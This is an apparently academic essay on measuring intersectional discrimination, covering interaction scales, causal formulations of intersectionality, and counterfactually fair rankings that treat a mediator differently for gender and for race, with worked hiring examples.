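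A crossover interaction, in which a factor raises the outcome in one group and lowers it in another, keeps its direction on every scale because changing the scale cannot turn a rise into a fall. *Annual Research Review* (2021), a survey of research on developmental disorders, identifies it as the exception to scale dependence. The gerrymandering classifier has a crossover, since being Black raises a man's chance from 0 to 100 percent and lowers a woman's from 100 to 0.

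Unless the interaction is a crossover, an analyst needs a reason to prefer one scale. VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both, but argue that analysts should always include the additive scale because it measures effects in numbers of people. In their example, a drug raises the cure rate from 2 to 5 percent in people with one genotype and from 4 to 10 percent in people with another. The ratio is 2.5 in both groups, but 100 doses cure three extra people in the first group and six in the second.

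This argument is harder to accept when it concerns discrimination. Suppose the moving company, with its cutoff at 1, can remove the race penalty for only 100 applicants. About nine more of them would get jobs if it chose Black men, and about four more if it chose Black women. The additive gain is larger for Black men, who are already better off than Black women, but the proportional gain is larger for Black women, whose chances would rise by a factor of 2.9, compared with 2.4 for Black men. An analyst who wants to help the most people and one who gives priority to the worst off could therefore make different choices from the same four rates.

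How the disadvantages arise can also suggest which scale to use. Suppose a company screens resumes and then interviews the remaining candidates. The screening passes 50 percent of men and 25 percent of women, and the interviewers accept 40 percent of white candidates and 20 percent of Black candidates. The final rates are 20 percent for white men, 10 percent for Black men, 10 percent for white women and 5 percent for Black women. Neither stage singles out Black women, and the multiplicative measure is exactly 1, but the additive interaction is +5 points. *Annual Research Review* favors the multiplicative scale for risks that act in successive stages like these. When evaluators subtract penalties from a single score, the natural scale is the score itself.

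The fairness criteria for merged categories differ in the same way. Kearns and colleagues' weighted gap uses differences between rates, while the 80 percent rule and Foulds and colleagues' differential fairness use ratios. Choosing a criterion therefore also involves choosing what it means for two disadvantages to combine.

### What researchers do in practice

Mahendran, Lizotte and Bauer also helped write a systematic review of quantitative research on intersectionality. It covered 707 articles published between 1989 and May 2020, of which 681 analyzed data. Of those 681, 28.8 percent used regressions with interaction terms, and 29.7 percent used regressions with merged groups, either as variables or to split the sample. So the two most common methods were often the same model in different notation. A further 17.3 percent used regressions without interaction terms, and these models assume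 that the effect of race is the same for women as for men.

Software defaults seem to have mostly determined the choice of scale. Of the 196 articles with interaction terms, 123 used logistic regression or a similar model, whose interaction coefficient is multiplicative by default. Only nine of these took the extra steps needed to report an additive interaction. VanderWeele and Knol cite an earlier check of 75 epidemiological studies in leading journals, which found that 61 percent looked for interaction or effect modification but only one study reported an additive measure.

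Nutrition researchers have done much the same more recently, according to *The Extent, Range, and Nature of Quantitative Nutrition Research* (2024), a review of studies on intersecting inequalities. Among 15 studies that used nonlinear regression with interaction terms, 11 tested for interaction only on the multiplicative scale, and two tested for it on the additive scale, either alone or with the multiplicative scale. Exceptions in other fields include *Intersectional disparities in mental healthcare utilization by sex and race/ethnicity* (2025), which uses one regression model for each scale.

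The systematic review also found more basic problems. About 27 percent of the 681 articles never explained what intersectionality is, and 47 percent cited none of the 45 methods papers that the reviewers looked for. Among the 617 articles that compared clearly defined groups, 81 percent used a method that let the result for each group vary freely, but only 58 percent reported results for all the groups they had set out to study. The reviewers also warn against treating a significant interaction term as proof of intersectionality, or its absence as disproof. Crenshaw's crossroads analogy supports this warning, because a Black woman can suffer sex discrimination exactly as a white woman does, without any interaction.

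Most of this research was also poorly suited to identifying causes, because more than 80 percent of the articles used cross-sectional data, which record people at one point in time. Such data can show that Black women have a worse outcome than the separate race and gender gaps would predict, but can seldom show what caused it.

### From a coefficient to a cause

An interaction coefficient compares averages, and averages can differ for reasons unrelated to how race and gender affect anyone. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (2022) makes the general point that an interaction may not have a meaningful causal interpretation.

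Suppose every applicant starts with a score of 60, and evaluators take off 6 points if the applicant is Black and 4 if the applicant is a woman. In one town the evaluators are strict and take another 10 points off everyone's score. A fifth of the white men, Black men and white women who apply come from that town, but 70 percent of the Black women do, because a local community group happened to pass on the advertisement. The average scores are 58 for white men, 52 for Black men, 54 for white women and 43 for Black women, which gives an interaction of −5. But for any one applicant, the effects of race and gender simply add. Changing a Black woman's race in the model does not move her to another town. The −5 comes from who applied, and it disappears if the analyst compares people from the same town.

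Adding variables to the regression does not always help. If the analyst adds lifting ability, the coefficients on race and gender describe only the direct effects. The analyst needs a causal graph to identify the town as a nuisance and lifting ability as a mediator, because both enter the regression as extra columns of data.

Even causal interaction is a narrower idea than interaction in intersectionality theory. *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* (2024), a guide to MAIHDA, distinguishes the interaction between two variables in a regression from the interaction between systems of oppression, such as sexism and racism, which are inseparable according to the theory.

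Bright, Malinsky and Thompson (2016) try to connect the theory to data in *Causally Interpreting Intersectionality Theory*. Social scientists had complained that they could not draw testable predictions from the literature on intersectionality, and Bright and colleagues reply that some of its characteristic claims are claims about causes, which graphical causal models can represent and data can test. (They also defend the assumption that membership in a demographic category can have effects at all.)

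They call one of these claims nonadditive intersectionality. It holds when the effect of belonging to two categories together differs from the sum of the effects of belonging to each. Let do(R = 1) stand for an intervention that sets everyone's race to Black. The claim is then that

E[Y | do(R = 1, G = 1)] − E[Y | do(R = 0, G = 0)]

is not equal to

(E[Y | do(R = 1)] − E[Y | do(R = 0)]) + (E[Y | do(G = 1)] − E[Y | do(G = 0)])

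The formula compares interventions, so the strict town no longer affects the result. If the evaluators' penalties are additive for each person, the two expressions are equal wherever Black women apply.

But the formula has a different weakness. The following derivation is not from Bright and colleagues. Suppose that race and gender are independent, that a share p of the applicants are Black and a share q are women, and that the equation a + bR + cG + dRG now describes what interventions would do. An intervention on race alone leaves some applicants men and some women, so its effect is an average over both:

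effect of race = b + qd

effect of gender = c + pd

The two effects sum to b + c + (p + q)d. The joint effect, which compares everyone as a Black woman with everyone as a white man, is b + c + d. The difference between them is

d(1 − p − q)

So the formula measures the interaction multiplied by a number that depends on the mix of applicants. Suppose the average scores are 100 for white men, 94 for Black men, 96 for white women and 80 for Black women. Then d is −10 and the joint effect is −20, whatever the mix.

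| Share Black (p) | Share women (q) | Effect of race | Effect of gender | Sum of the two | Joint effect minus sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | −10 | −6 | −16 | −4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −11 | −9 | −20 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | −13 | −10 | −23 | +3 |

The difference is zero whenever p + q = 1, however large the interaction is. If p + q is greater than 1, the difference has the wrong sign, and Black women seem to do better than the separate effects predict. In the gerrymandering classifier example, half the applicants are Black and half are women, so p + q = 1. Race and gender each have an effect of 0, and the joint effect is also 0 because the classifier rejects both white men and Black women. By this formula, the most extreme interaction possible would count as additive.

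Measuring every effect from the same reference group, as VanderWeele and Knol do from the start, fixes the problem. With white men as the reference, the effect of race is the score of Black men minus that of white men, or −6, and the effect of gender is −4. The joint effect of −20 then differs from their sum by exactly d = −10 in every row of the table. Bright and colleagues' idea needs only two changes, from do(R = 1) to do(R = 1, G = 0) and from do(G = 1) to do(R = 0, G = 1).

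White men are a convenient reference group, but *The Unheeded Layers of Health Inequity* (2025) objects that using white people as the default norm is a value judgment and changes the relative size of the effects for everyone else. In this example, the effect of race is 6 points if the analyst starts from white men and 16 if she starts from Black women and asks what they would gain by being white. The interaction is 10 points either way, so the choice of reference group matters a good deal for claims about race alone and much less for claims about the combination of race and gender.

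Group averages still do not show how many individuals are harmed by the combination itself. VanderWeele and Knol describe a stronger, mechanistic kind of interaction, in which some people would have the outcome if both factors were present but not if only one were. In hiring, the company would reject such a person as a Black woman but accept the same person as a Black man or as a white woman. Suppose the company would reject 75 percent of applicants if all were Black women, 30 percent if all were Black men and 30 percent if all were white women. Of that 75 percent, the company would also reject at most 30 percent of the whole pool as Black men and at most another 30 percent as white women, which leaves at least 15 percent whom it would reject only as Black women.

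These people would pass the court's "but for" test on either attribute, since changing either one alone would get them hired. For the people in Crenshaw's basement, changing only one attribute would make no difference. Both groups may exist at the same company, so a single interaction coefficient can average over two different experiences of having two disadvantages.

### Causes that act only in some groups

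Bright and colleagues' other notion is switch intersectionality, in which belonging to a combination of groups turns a causal process on or off. Suppose the police in some state ask for immigration papers during traffic stops, but only from drivers who look Latino to them. An undocumented Latino driver can then be deported because of a broken taillight. A Latino citizen has to show papers but can drive on, and an undocumented white driver isn't asked for any. The causal arrow from traffic stop to deportation exists only for people who are undocumented and look Latino to the officers.

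An ordinary causal graph does not show this, because it includes an arrow if one variable affects another for anybody. A multinet uses a separate graph for each group, so an arrow can appear in one and be missing from the rest. The groups can be the values of a merged category, and the multinet also shows which processes operate in each.

A switch may not show up in the group averages. Suppose half the applicants in every group at the moving company have a referral from a current employee. Without a referral, white men average 55 points and the other three groups average 50. A referral adds 10 points for everyone except Black women, for whom it adds nothing. The overall averages are 60 for white men, 55 for Black men, 55 for white women and 50 for Black women, so the interaction between race and gender is zero. An analyst who had data only on race and gender would find nothing unusual about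 Black women. But giving more applicants a referral would raise the average of every group except Black women.

A regression can also represent this if the analyst includes the referral and its products with race, with gender, and with both. Switch intersectionality is therefore not an argument against interaction terms in general, but it does mean that the product of race and gender is sometimes the wrong term. To choose the right one, the analyst must first suspect that referrals matter.

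### Fairness as the absence of interaction

If intersectionality means that attributes combine in a special way, a procedure might count as intersectionally fair when they do not, as *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues, 2021) proposes. Global sensitivity analysis is a set of methods that engineers use to find which inputs of a complicated model drive its output. Its best-known measure, the Sobol' index, is the variance of the average output across an input's values, divided by the output's total variance. An index of 0 for gender means that men and women have the same average score.

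When an output is the product of two independent attributes, the index can be 0 for each attribute and 1 for the pair, as with the gerrymandering classifier. Bénesse and colleagues therefore describe intersectional fairness as the condition that several sensitive attributes "do not have any joint influence on the output".

If this were the only condition, a company could take 30 points off every woman's score and another 30 off every Black applicant's score and still pass. Black women would end up 60 points below white men, but the penalties add, so there is no joint influence beyond the separate ones. A company whose averages are 100 for white men, 99 for Black men, 99 for white women and 96 for Black women would fail, because the interaction is −2. Yet a Black woman would almost certainly prefer to apply to the second company, where Black women average only 4 points less than white men.

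Bénesse and colleagues write that the condition covers only the influence that comes from interactions, and that people usually want ordinary fairness for each attribute as well. Their formal definition is stricter than this description because it requires the index for all the attributes together to be zero. The first company would fail that test, since the joint index also includes penalties that add. However, they also state that if an attribute has no influence of any kind, every combination that includes it is intersectionally fair, which is true only if the definition covers only interactions. If an output depends on gender and not on race, race has no influence, but the index for race and gender together is still above zero.

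Whether the narrower condition is met also depends on the scale of the outcome. In the example with normal scores, the company's scores have no interaction and would be intersectionally fair under this condition, but its hiring decisions would not be if it applied a cutoff of 1. Lowering the cutoff to −0.5 would make the decisions fair under this condition, because the additive interaction in selection rates would then be exactly zero. Black women's selection rate would be 30.9 percent and white men's 69.1 percent.

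Bénesse and colleagues have a measure that covers both requirements, the total Sobol' index. It includes an attribute's separate influence and every interaction involving it. Requiring the index to be zero for race and for gender would rule out both companies. It would also stop the moving company from ranking people on lifting ability, as counterfactual fairness would. Bénesse and colleagues acknowledge that a definition covering everything may be too restrictive to use.

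Their framework has a milder version of the index that ignores influence passing through other inputs and so detects only direct effects. An analyst could require the strict index to be zero for race and the milder one to be zero for gender. The moving company could then act on differences in lifting ability that come from gender but not on those that come from race. Bénesse and colleagues do not combine the indices this way. The rule would not depend on interaction, since it makes sense even if the effects of race and gender are purely additive, but it does need race and gender as separate inputs, each with its own standard.

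## Setting different rules for different attributes on the same causal path

To rank applicants under a rule that accepts lifting ability for gender but not for race, the moving company needs a corrected score for each person. Yang and colleagues get this score, called the counterfactual score, by setting everyone's gender and race in a causal model to those of a baseline group and recomputing the original score. How much of a person's lifting ability the company recomputes depends on whether lifting ability is resolving for gender, for race, for both or for neither.

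### The counterfactual score

Their model has one equation for lifting ability X and one for the score Y:

X = f_X(G, R) + ε_X

Y = f_Y(X, G, R) + ε_Y

In their examples, f_Y is the weighted sum β₀ + β₁X + η_G G + η_R R + η_RG RG, and f_X has the same form without the X term. The η coefficients in f_Y measure the direct effects of gender, race and their combination.

Take an applicant with gender g, race r and lifting ability x. The analyst works out her two errors from the equations, chooses a baseline group with gender g₀ and race r₀, picks a value x′ for her lifting ability, and computes

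Y′ = f_Y(x′, g₀, r₀) + ε_Y

The direct effects of gender and race always take their baseline values, so the choice of rule affects only x′. Yang and colleagues call lifting ability semi-resolving if it is resolving for one attribute but not the other. The table gives x′ for each case, and the last two columns apply it to the Black woman from the earlier example, with white men as the baseline group. The equations were X = 60 − 10G − 5R and Y = 10 + 0.8X − 4G − 6R. Her lifting ability was 50 and her score was 42, with errors of 5 for X and 2 for Y.

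| Lifting ability is resolving for | x′ | Her x′ | Her score Y′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes | x, as observed | 50 | 52 |
| Gender only | f_X(g, r₀) + ε_X | 55 | 56 |
| Race only | f_X(g₀, r) + ε_X | 60 | 60 |
| Neither | f_X(g₀, r₀) + ε_X | 65 | 64 |

In the second row, her lifting ability becomes what the model predicts for a white woman, plus her own error of 5.

The semi-resolving formula came late. In the 2020 preprint, Yang and colleagues gave formulas only for the first and last rows of the table.

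### What makes a ranking counterfactually fair

Yang and colleagues adapt Kusner and colleagues' definition of fairness from predictions to rankings. Write A for an applicant's gender and race together, and τ̂ for the procedure that turns scores into ranks. A ranking is counterfactually fair if

P(τ̂(Y_{A←a}) = k | X = x, A = a) = P(τ̂(Y_{A←a′}) = k | X = x, A = a)

for every rank k, every x and every pair of different groups a and a′. An applicant's chance of coming first, second or last must therefore be the same as it would have been in any other group. The procedure breaks ties at random, and if a mediator is resolving, the analyst holds it fixed when working out what would have happened.

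Ranking applicants by their observed scores can fail this test, as it can with one attribute. Yang and colleagues instead estimate the causal model's equations from data, compute the score each applicant would have had as a member of the same baseline group, and rank applicants by those scores. They prove that this ranking is counterfactually fair if the causal model is correct and the data are sufficient to estimate it.

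The proof depends on which personal quantities remain in the formula for Y′. When lifting ability is resolving for neither attribute, the formula no longer contains her own gender or race. The only personal quantities left are her errors, which do not depend on her group, so imagining her in a different group does not change Y′. When lifting ability is resolving for both, the formula also contains her observed x, but the definition holds x fixed.

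Yang and colleagues say the proof for the semi-resolving case is similar and do not write it out. If lifting ability is resolving for gender only, her own gender still appears in f_X(g, r₀). Her score stays the same only if the imagined change of gender applies to the direct path and not to the gender in f_X. This is a reasonable way to extend "holding the mediator fixed", but it means the test itself changes gender on one path and not the other.

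If a company trains an algorithm on corrected scores to rank future applicants, it must also correct those applicants' data, because the guarantee can otherwise fail.

### Four rules for one mediator

A simpler version of the moving company, with no errors, makes it easier to compare whole groups. Let

X = 10 − 4G − 2R

Y = X − G − R

and let white men be the baseline group. Women lose 4 points through lifting ability and 1 point directly. Black applicants lose 2 points through lifting ability and 1 point directly.

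| Group | X | Observed score | Resolving for both | Resolving for neither | Resolving for gender only | Resolving for race only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Black men | 8 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| White women | 6 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Black women | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 8 |

If lifting ability is resolving for both attributes, the company removes only the direct penalties, and each score equals the person's lifting ability. If it is resolving for neither, the company removes all differences between the groups. In each of the last two columns, the company removes all differences due to one attribute and keeps only those that the other attribute causes through lifting ability.

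Suppose one person from each group applies for two jobs. The two men get the jobs if the company sorts applicants by their observed scores, or if it treats lifting ability as resolving for both attributes or for gender only. If lifting ability is resolving for race only, the white man and the white woman get the jobs. If it is resolving for neither, the company has to draw lots. With the same applicants, then, the choice between the two semi-resolving rules determines whether the Black man or the white woman gets a job.

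Yang and colleagues describe the choice of baseline as essentially arbitrary, and their own procedure sets everyone to the most disadvantaged group. If everyone in the example becomes a Black woman instead of a white man, all the scores in a column fall by the same amount: 2 if lifting ability is resolving for both attributes, 4 if for gender only, 6 if for race only, and 8 if for neither. No one's rank changes, because gender and race have additive effects on lifting ability. When the effects are not additive, the choice of baseline can change the ranking.

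### Path-specific fairness

The idea of accepting some causal paths and rejecting others is older than its use for several attributes. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect of a sensitive attribute on an outcome along paths that society does not allow. They take their cue from an American court, which wrote in a 1996 employment case that the central question was whether the employer would have done the same had the employee been of a different race, age or sex "and everything else had been the same". For gender at the moving company, this is the quantity

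Y(g′, X(g))

In statistics, a nested counterfactual is a hypothetical value that contains another hypothetical value. An example is the score a person would get if the evaluators took her gender to be g′ while her lifting ability stayed what it was under her actual gender g.

Whether a causal path is unfair depends on the case. Nabi and Shpitser give the example of a physical fitness test, which may be appropriate for construction workers but not for accountants. *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (2019) notes that physical strength can be resolving when a company hires for a physical job and non-resolving elsewhere. The mediator's status varies by job in both examples, whereas Yang and colleagues let it vary by attribute within the same job.

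An analyst can put a number on the unfair part. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) defines it for a set of unfair paths ρ as

Δ^ρ = E[Y(1, 0; ρ) − Y(0)]

where Y(1, 0; ρ) is the outcome when the attribute has the value 1 along the paths in ρ and 0 along all the others. In the four-rule example, the unfair effect of gender is −1 if only the direct path is unfair and −5 if both paths are. For race, the two figures are −1 and −3. Adding the right pair back to a Black woman's observed score of 2 gives every entry in her row of the table:

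- resolving for both: 2 + 1 + 1 = 4
- resolving for neither: 2 + 5 + 3 = 10
- resolving for gender only: 2 + 1 + 3 = 6
- resolving for race only: 2 + 5 + 1 = 8

With separate attributes, the semi-resolving rules require no new kind of effect, because the analyst chooses a different set of unfair paths for each attribute.

Removing an unfair effect from decisions is harder than defining it. Nabi and Shpitser look for a "fair world", a probability distribution that keeps the unfair effect within chosen limits while staying as close as possible to the real one. To make a prediction, they average over the mediators that the attribute has affected unfairly. If a moving company does not accept lifting ability as a reason for differences and knows nothing else about its applicants, this method would give them all the same predicted score.

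Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, object that averaging discards information that is fair to use. A woman who lifts 5 points more than the model predicts for someone like her should keep those 5 points. Chiappa and Gillam therefore correct the mediator instead of discarding it. They compute the usual counterfactual, but set the attribute to its baseline value only on the unfair arrows. Yang and colleagues do the same with two attributes.

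Correcting arrows can also give a different answer from holding a mediator fixed. Suppose employers have turned women away from physical work, so that men have 5 years of experience and women have 2. Lifting ability is 8 plus the years of experience, minus 4 for women, and the company ranks applicants on lifting ability alone. Men score 13 and women score 6. If lifting ability is resolving, the company keeps a woman's score of 6, even though she lost 3 points because employers turned women away. Chiappa and Gillam's method would set her gender to "man" only on the arrow into experience, which gives her 5 years of experience and a score of 9. Removing every effect of gender would give her a score of 13.

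A mediator can therefore be partly acceptable even with only one sensitive attribute, because some of its causes are acceptable and others are not. (Yang and colleagues list a limit of their framework that applies here, models in which one mediator affects another.) In the semi-resolving case, the causes are gender and race themselves, and one is acceptable while the other is not.

### Why a merged category has only two of the four rules

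Chiappa and Gillam assume for simplicity that the sensitive attribute has two values, one of them the baseline, and say this assumption "can readily be relaxed". Many others also start with two values. *PC-Fairness* (2019), which offers a single definition to cover several earlier ones, gives the protected attribute a favorable and an unfavorable value. *SPARC* (Tian, He and colleagues, 2024) extends path-specific fairness to data such as chest X-rays, using one value on the direct path and the other on the indirect path. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) presents a software tool that can split an indirect effect among several mediators but analyzes one protected attribute at a time.

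With two values, an analyst can assign each path either the person's own value or the baseline value. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) gives the example of changing an applicant's race only along the path that runs from race through education and test scores to a college's decision, while every other path keeps the applicant's actual race. The paper also notes that changing the attribute along every path gives ordinary counterfactual fairness.

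Merging gender and race produces one attribute with four values. If the analyst still has only the same two options, a Black woman's path through lifting ability can carry either her own value, "Black woman", or the baseline value, "white man". The first gives her a lifting ability of 4, as when lifting ability is resolving for both attributes, and the second gives her 10, as when it is resolving for neither. If lifting ability is resolving only for gender, she gets 6, a white woman's lifting ability. If it is resolving only for race, she gets 8, a Black man's. The two options can't produce 6 or 8 because white women and Black men are neither her own group nor the baseline.

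Choosing between the two options separately for each group would not help. Under the gender-only rule, white men and white women can keep their own value on this path and Black men can take the baseline value, but Black women need a third value. The same problem affects anyone who differs from the baseline group in both attributes. If Black women were the baseline, it would affect white men.

With k attributes and m mediators, the company has to decide whether each mediator is resolving for each attribute. That is km decisions, so there are 2^(km) possible rules. A merged category that gives each mediator a single status allows only 2^m of these rules, and the number it leaves out grows quickly as attributes or mediators are added.

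| Attributes | Mediators | Rules with separate attributes | Rules with a merged category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 1,024 | 32 |
| 3 | 2 | 64 | 4 |

Two of these rules can give the same scores if an arrow is missing from the causal graph. In Yang and colleagues' simulated data, for instance, race does not affect lifting ability, so treating lifting ability as resolving for race does not change the scores, and the four rules produce only two distinct sets of scores.

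Extra rules are useful only if at least one of them is right for some real decision. An employer with five mediators and two attributes would have to defend ten decisions, and might never want most of the 1,024 possible combinations. Kilbertus and colleagues preferred to judge variables instead of paths partly because judging every path is "tedious in practice".

### Is the difference only bookkeeping?

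A defender of merging can reject the restriction to two options. *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) defines an edge intervention, which sets a variable to one value for one arrow and to a different value for another. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) extends this to interventions that use more than two values of the same variable. With this tool, the analyst can set A to "white woman" on the arrow into lifting ability and to "white man" on the arrow into the score. A Black woman in the four-rule example then gets a lifting ability of 6 and a score of 6, the same as under the gender-only rule.

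The same method works for all the other rules, however many attributes and mediators there are. It also uses the same data. If nothing unmeasured affects both lifting ability and the score, then the average score for Black women under the gender-only rule is

Σ_x E[Y | A = white man, X = x] × P(X = x | A = white woman)

With separate attributes, the analyst would write "G = 0, R = 0" instead of "A = white man" and "G = 1, R = 0" instead of "A = white woman", and would get the same number from any dataset. On this view, Yang and colleagues contribute only a convenient notation.

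This is the most serious objection to their claim, and it is correct about the numbers. However, the merged category allows far more than the four rules in the table. To specify what happens on the arrow into lifting ability, the analyst has to assign one of four values to each of four groups, which can be done in 4⁴ = 256 ways. One of them treats Black women as Black men, white women as Black women, and everyone else as white women. The four rules in the table each keep or replace a person's gender and, separately, keep or replace their race, but a list of four categories doesn't show which of the 256 assignments do this. With ten two-valued attributes, the analyst would have to list 1,024 substitutions for each mediator, or make ten decisions about attributes and work out the list from those.

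A defender who finds the reason in the labels, because "Black woman" and "white woman" visibly differ only in race, is already reading each label as two attributes. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) merges sex and race in a standard census dataset into one variable, coded 0 for white men, 1 for white women, 2 for non-white men and 3 for non-white women. One of its fairness measures is the gap between the highest and lowest rates of favorable predictions among the four groups. Shuffling the codes doesn't change that gap, because the measure uses them only to identify which people belong to the same group.

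In these codes, the gender-only rule replaces 2 with 0 and 3 with 1, and leaves 0 and 1 as they are. Someone who saw only the codes could not tell why 3 should become 1 instead of 2, the replacement that the race-only rule would require. If the groups were numbered differently, the rule would have to change too. To explain the substitution, the analyst has to say that groups 1 and 3 have the same gender and that racial differences in lifting ability are not acceptable. The merged category can therefore reproduce the gender-only rule only if the analyst separates it into gender and race again.

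Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, who developed edge interventions, had a related concern. They advise using these interventions only where one can at least imagine assigning just the component of a treatment that affects a particular consequence. In their example, if smoking causes heart disease only through nicotine, nicotine-free cigarettes would remove smoking's effect on heart disease and leave its other effects in place.

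Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020) work out a similar example in detail in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*. Nicotine raises blood pressure, which can cause a heart attack, and the other toxins in cigarettes cause heart attacks without affecting blood pressure. Researchers want to know how many heart attacks smokers would have if their blood pressure were that of non-smokers. The nested counterfactual for this is Y(a = 1, M(a = 0)), where A is smoking, M is blood pressure and Y is heart attack. Researchers cannot observe it directly in an experiment on smoking alone, because no one can both smoke and not smoke.

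Robins and colleagues replace smoking with two variables, N for nicotine and O for everything else. The quantity then becomes Y(n = 0, o = 1), the outcome for people who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes. Researchers could test a prediction about it in a trial once such cigarettes existed. The two approaches can give the same formula for the data, but Robins and colleagues stress that they refer to different causal effects because they involve interventions on different variables.

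They also explain why the components need a meaning of their own. Anyone can define two artificial variables that copy A and put them in the graph in place of N and O. The data will agree with that graph, but only trivially, because the copies always have the same value. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026), which applies the approach to educational tests, similarly requires components to be "conceptually meaningful".

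Gender and race are easier to separate than the parts of a cigarette in one respect. Everyone in the smoking data has either both components or neither, whereas white women and Black men are real groups whose lifting ability the company can measure. But the existence of these groups does not show that changing a person's race in the model while leaving her gender alone is meaningful. If race and gender cannot be treated as separate causes, substituting "white woman" is no more justified than using the artificial copies, and this reply to the objection fails.

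Separating the attributes does not remove the need for edge interventions either. Under the gender-only rule, a Black woman's race becomes "white" on both arrows, which is an ordinary intervention. But her gender is "woman" on the arrow into lifting ability and "man" on the arrow into the score. By Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen's standard, gender must then have components too. Nabi and Shpitser mention experiments in which researchers send out identical resumes under different names, and these suggest what one component might be. The experiments concern race, but a company could also put a man's name on a woman's application, which would change the gender that evaluators see without changing how much she can lift.

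The reply does not help with rules that give each mediator the same status for every attribute. Under those rules, a merged category can use the person's own value on the arrows the company accepts and the baseline value on the rest. It will then give the same counterfactual scores as separate attributes, even when the equations contain interaction terms. Merging is therefore enough beyond "the simplest cases" that Yang and colleagues mention, even in models with many mediators, as long as none of them is semi-resolving.

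## When attributes jointly affect the mediator

In the four-rule example, being Black lowers lifting ability by 2 points for men and women alike. Suppose instead that Black women lose another 2 points, which neither Black men nor white women lose:

X = 10 − 4G − 2R − 2GR

The score is still Y = X − G − R. Average lifting ability is then 10 for white men, 8 for Black men, 6 for white women and 2 for Black women. The company accepts lifting ability as a ground for differences by gender but not by race, so in the equation for X it keeps each applicant's own gender and must choose one race for everyone. Setting race to white gives an average lifting ability of 10 for men and 6 for women, a gap of 4. Setting it to Black gives 8 and 2, a gap of 6.

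Yang and colleagues do not discuss this case, but it matters for individual applicants. For example, a man's error for lifting ability might be 0 and a woman's +5, with no error in the score equation for either.

| Baseline race | His lifting ability | Her lifting ability | Who ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10 | 11 | The woman |
| Black | 8 | 7 | The man |

Removing the direct penalties does not change this order. The company uses the same baseline gender and race for both of them in the score equation, so both scores shift equally.

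The order of a man and a woman flips between the white and Black baselines if her error exceeds his by more than 4 but less than 6. If errors in lifting ability are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4, and the score equation has no error term, a randomly chosen woman outranks a randomly chosen man 24 percent of the time with a white baseline and 14 percent with a Black one.

Yang and colleagues call the choice of baseline "essentially arbitrary", although they add that it could depend on the problem and leave the question to future work. With their equation for the score, the choice makes no difference to the order of applicants in two cases:

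- resolving for both: Y′ = β₁x + ε_Y + constant
- resolving for neither: Y′ = β₁ε_X + ε_Y + constant

The baseline group affects only the constant, which is the same for everyone. This is true even if the equation for lifting ability contains a product of race and gender. When lifting ability is resolving for gender only, the formula is

Y′ = β₁(f_X(g, r₀) + ε_X) + ε_Y + constant

Here the baseline race r₀ appears in a term that differs between men and women, and in the example that term is 4 + 2r₀ lower for women. The baseline gender still affects only the constant. Under the race-only rule, the baseline gender matters instead, and white applicants lead Black applicants by 2 points if everyone becomes a man and by 4 if everyone becomes a woman.

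According to Yang and colleagues, ranking by counterfactual scores is counterfactually fair whichever group is fixed as the baseline. Two rankings can therefore both satisfy the definition even if they put the same man and woman in opposite orders. Yang and colleagues usually choose the most disadvantaged group as the baseline. In this example that group is Black women, so the choice produces the larger gap and is worse for women.

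### Assigning the joint effect to race or to gender

A Black woman's expected lifting ability is 8 points below a white man's. Changing only her race would restore 4 points, and changing only her gender would restore 6. These add up to 10 because 2 of the points are counted twice. She loses those 2 points only because she is both Black and a woman, so either change would restore them. A "but for" test would therefore attribute the full 2 points to race and again to gender.

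Epidemiologists who describe inequalities can avoid double counting by listing the joint part separately. *Disparities in fruit and vegetable intake* explains one such method, which starts from the gap between the doubly disadvantaged and the doubly advantaged group, called the joint disparity. The method divides this gap into a referent disparity for each attribute and an excess intersectional disparity for the combination. Here the 8 points would be 4 for gender, 2 for race and 2 for both together. (In real data these are differences between averages and need not be causal effects. *Estimation and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition in Heath Disparity Research* (2020) gives the lack of randomization as one reason.)

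That works as a description, but the moving company needs a single score for each applicant, so it has to decide whether to give Black women the 2 points. It cannot withhold them by calling them an effect of gender, because race would still be acting through lifting ability. If white men and Black men both had a lifting ability of 10 after the correction, white women would have 6 and Black women 4. The company must treat Black and white women with the same errors alike. It can restore the 2 points to Black women, which is the white baseline, or take 2 points from white women, which ranks people in the same order as the Black baseline.

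This limits how much separating the attributes helps the company. A merged category allowed 256 possible substitutions on the arrow into lifting ability. The gender-only rule leaves only the two that keep everyone's gender and give everyone the same race, but it does not determine which of the two to use.

The regression coefficients do not settle it either. In the equation above, the coefficient on gender is −4. Yang and colleagues code men and white applicants as 1 instead, which would turn the same four averages into

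X = 2 + 6G + 4R − 2GR

An analyst who takes the coefficient on G to be "the effect of gender" would get a gap of 4 from one coding and 6 from the other.

The white baseline may still seem more natural. Suppose the man and woman in the table are both white. She actually lifts 11 and he lifts 10, but he ranks first under the Black baseline, even though the company accepts lifting ability as a ground for differences by gender and neither of them has lost anything because of race. If they are both Black, he actually lifts 8 and she lifts 7, and their order is reversed under the white baseline instead. That reversal is easy to defend if she lacks the extra points because of racial exclusion. Whether she does depends on how the averages came about, and at least two histories fit them.

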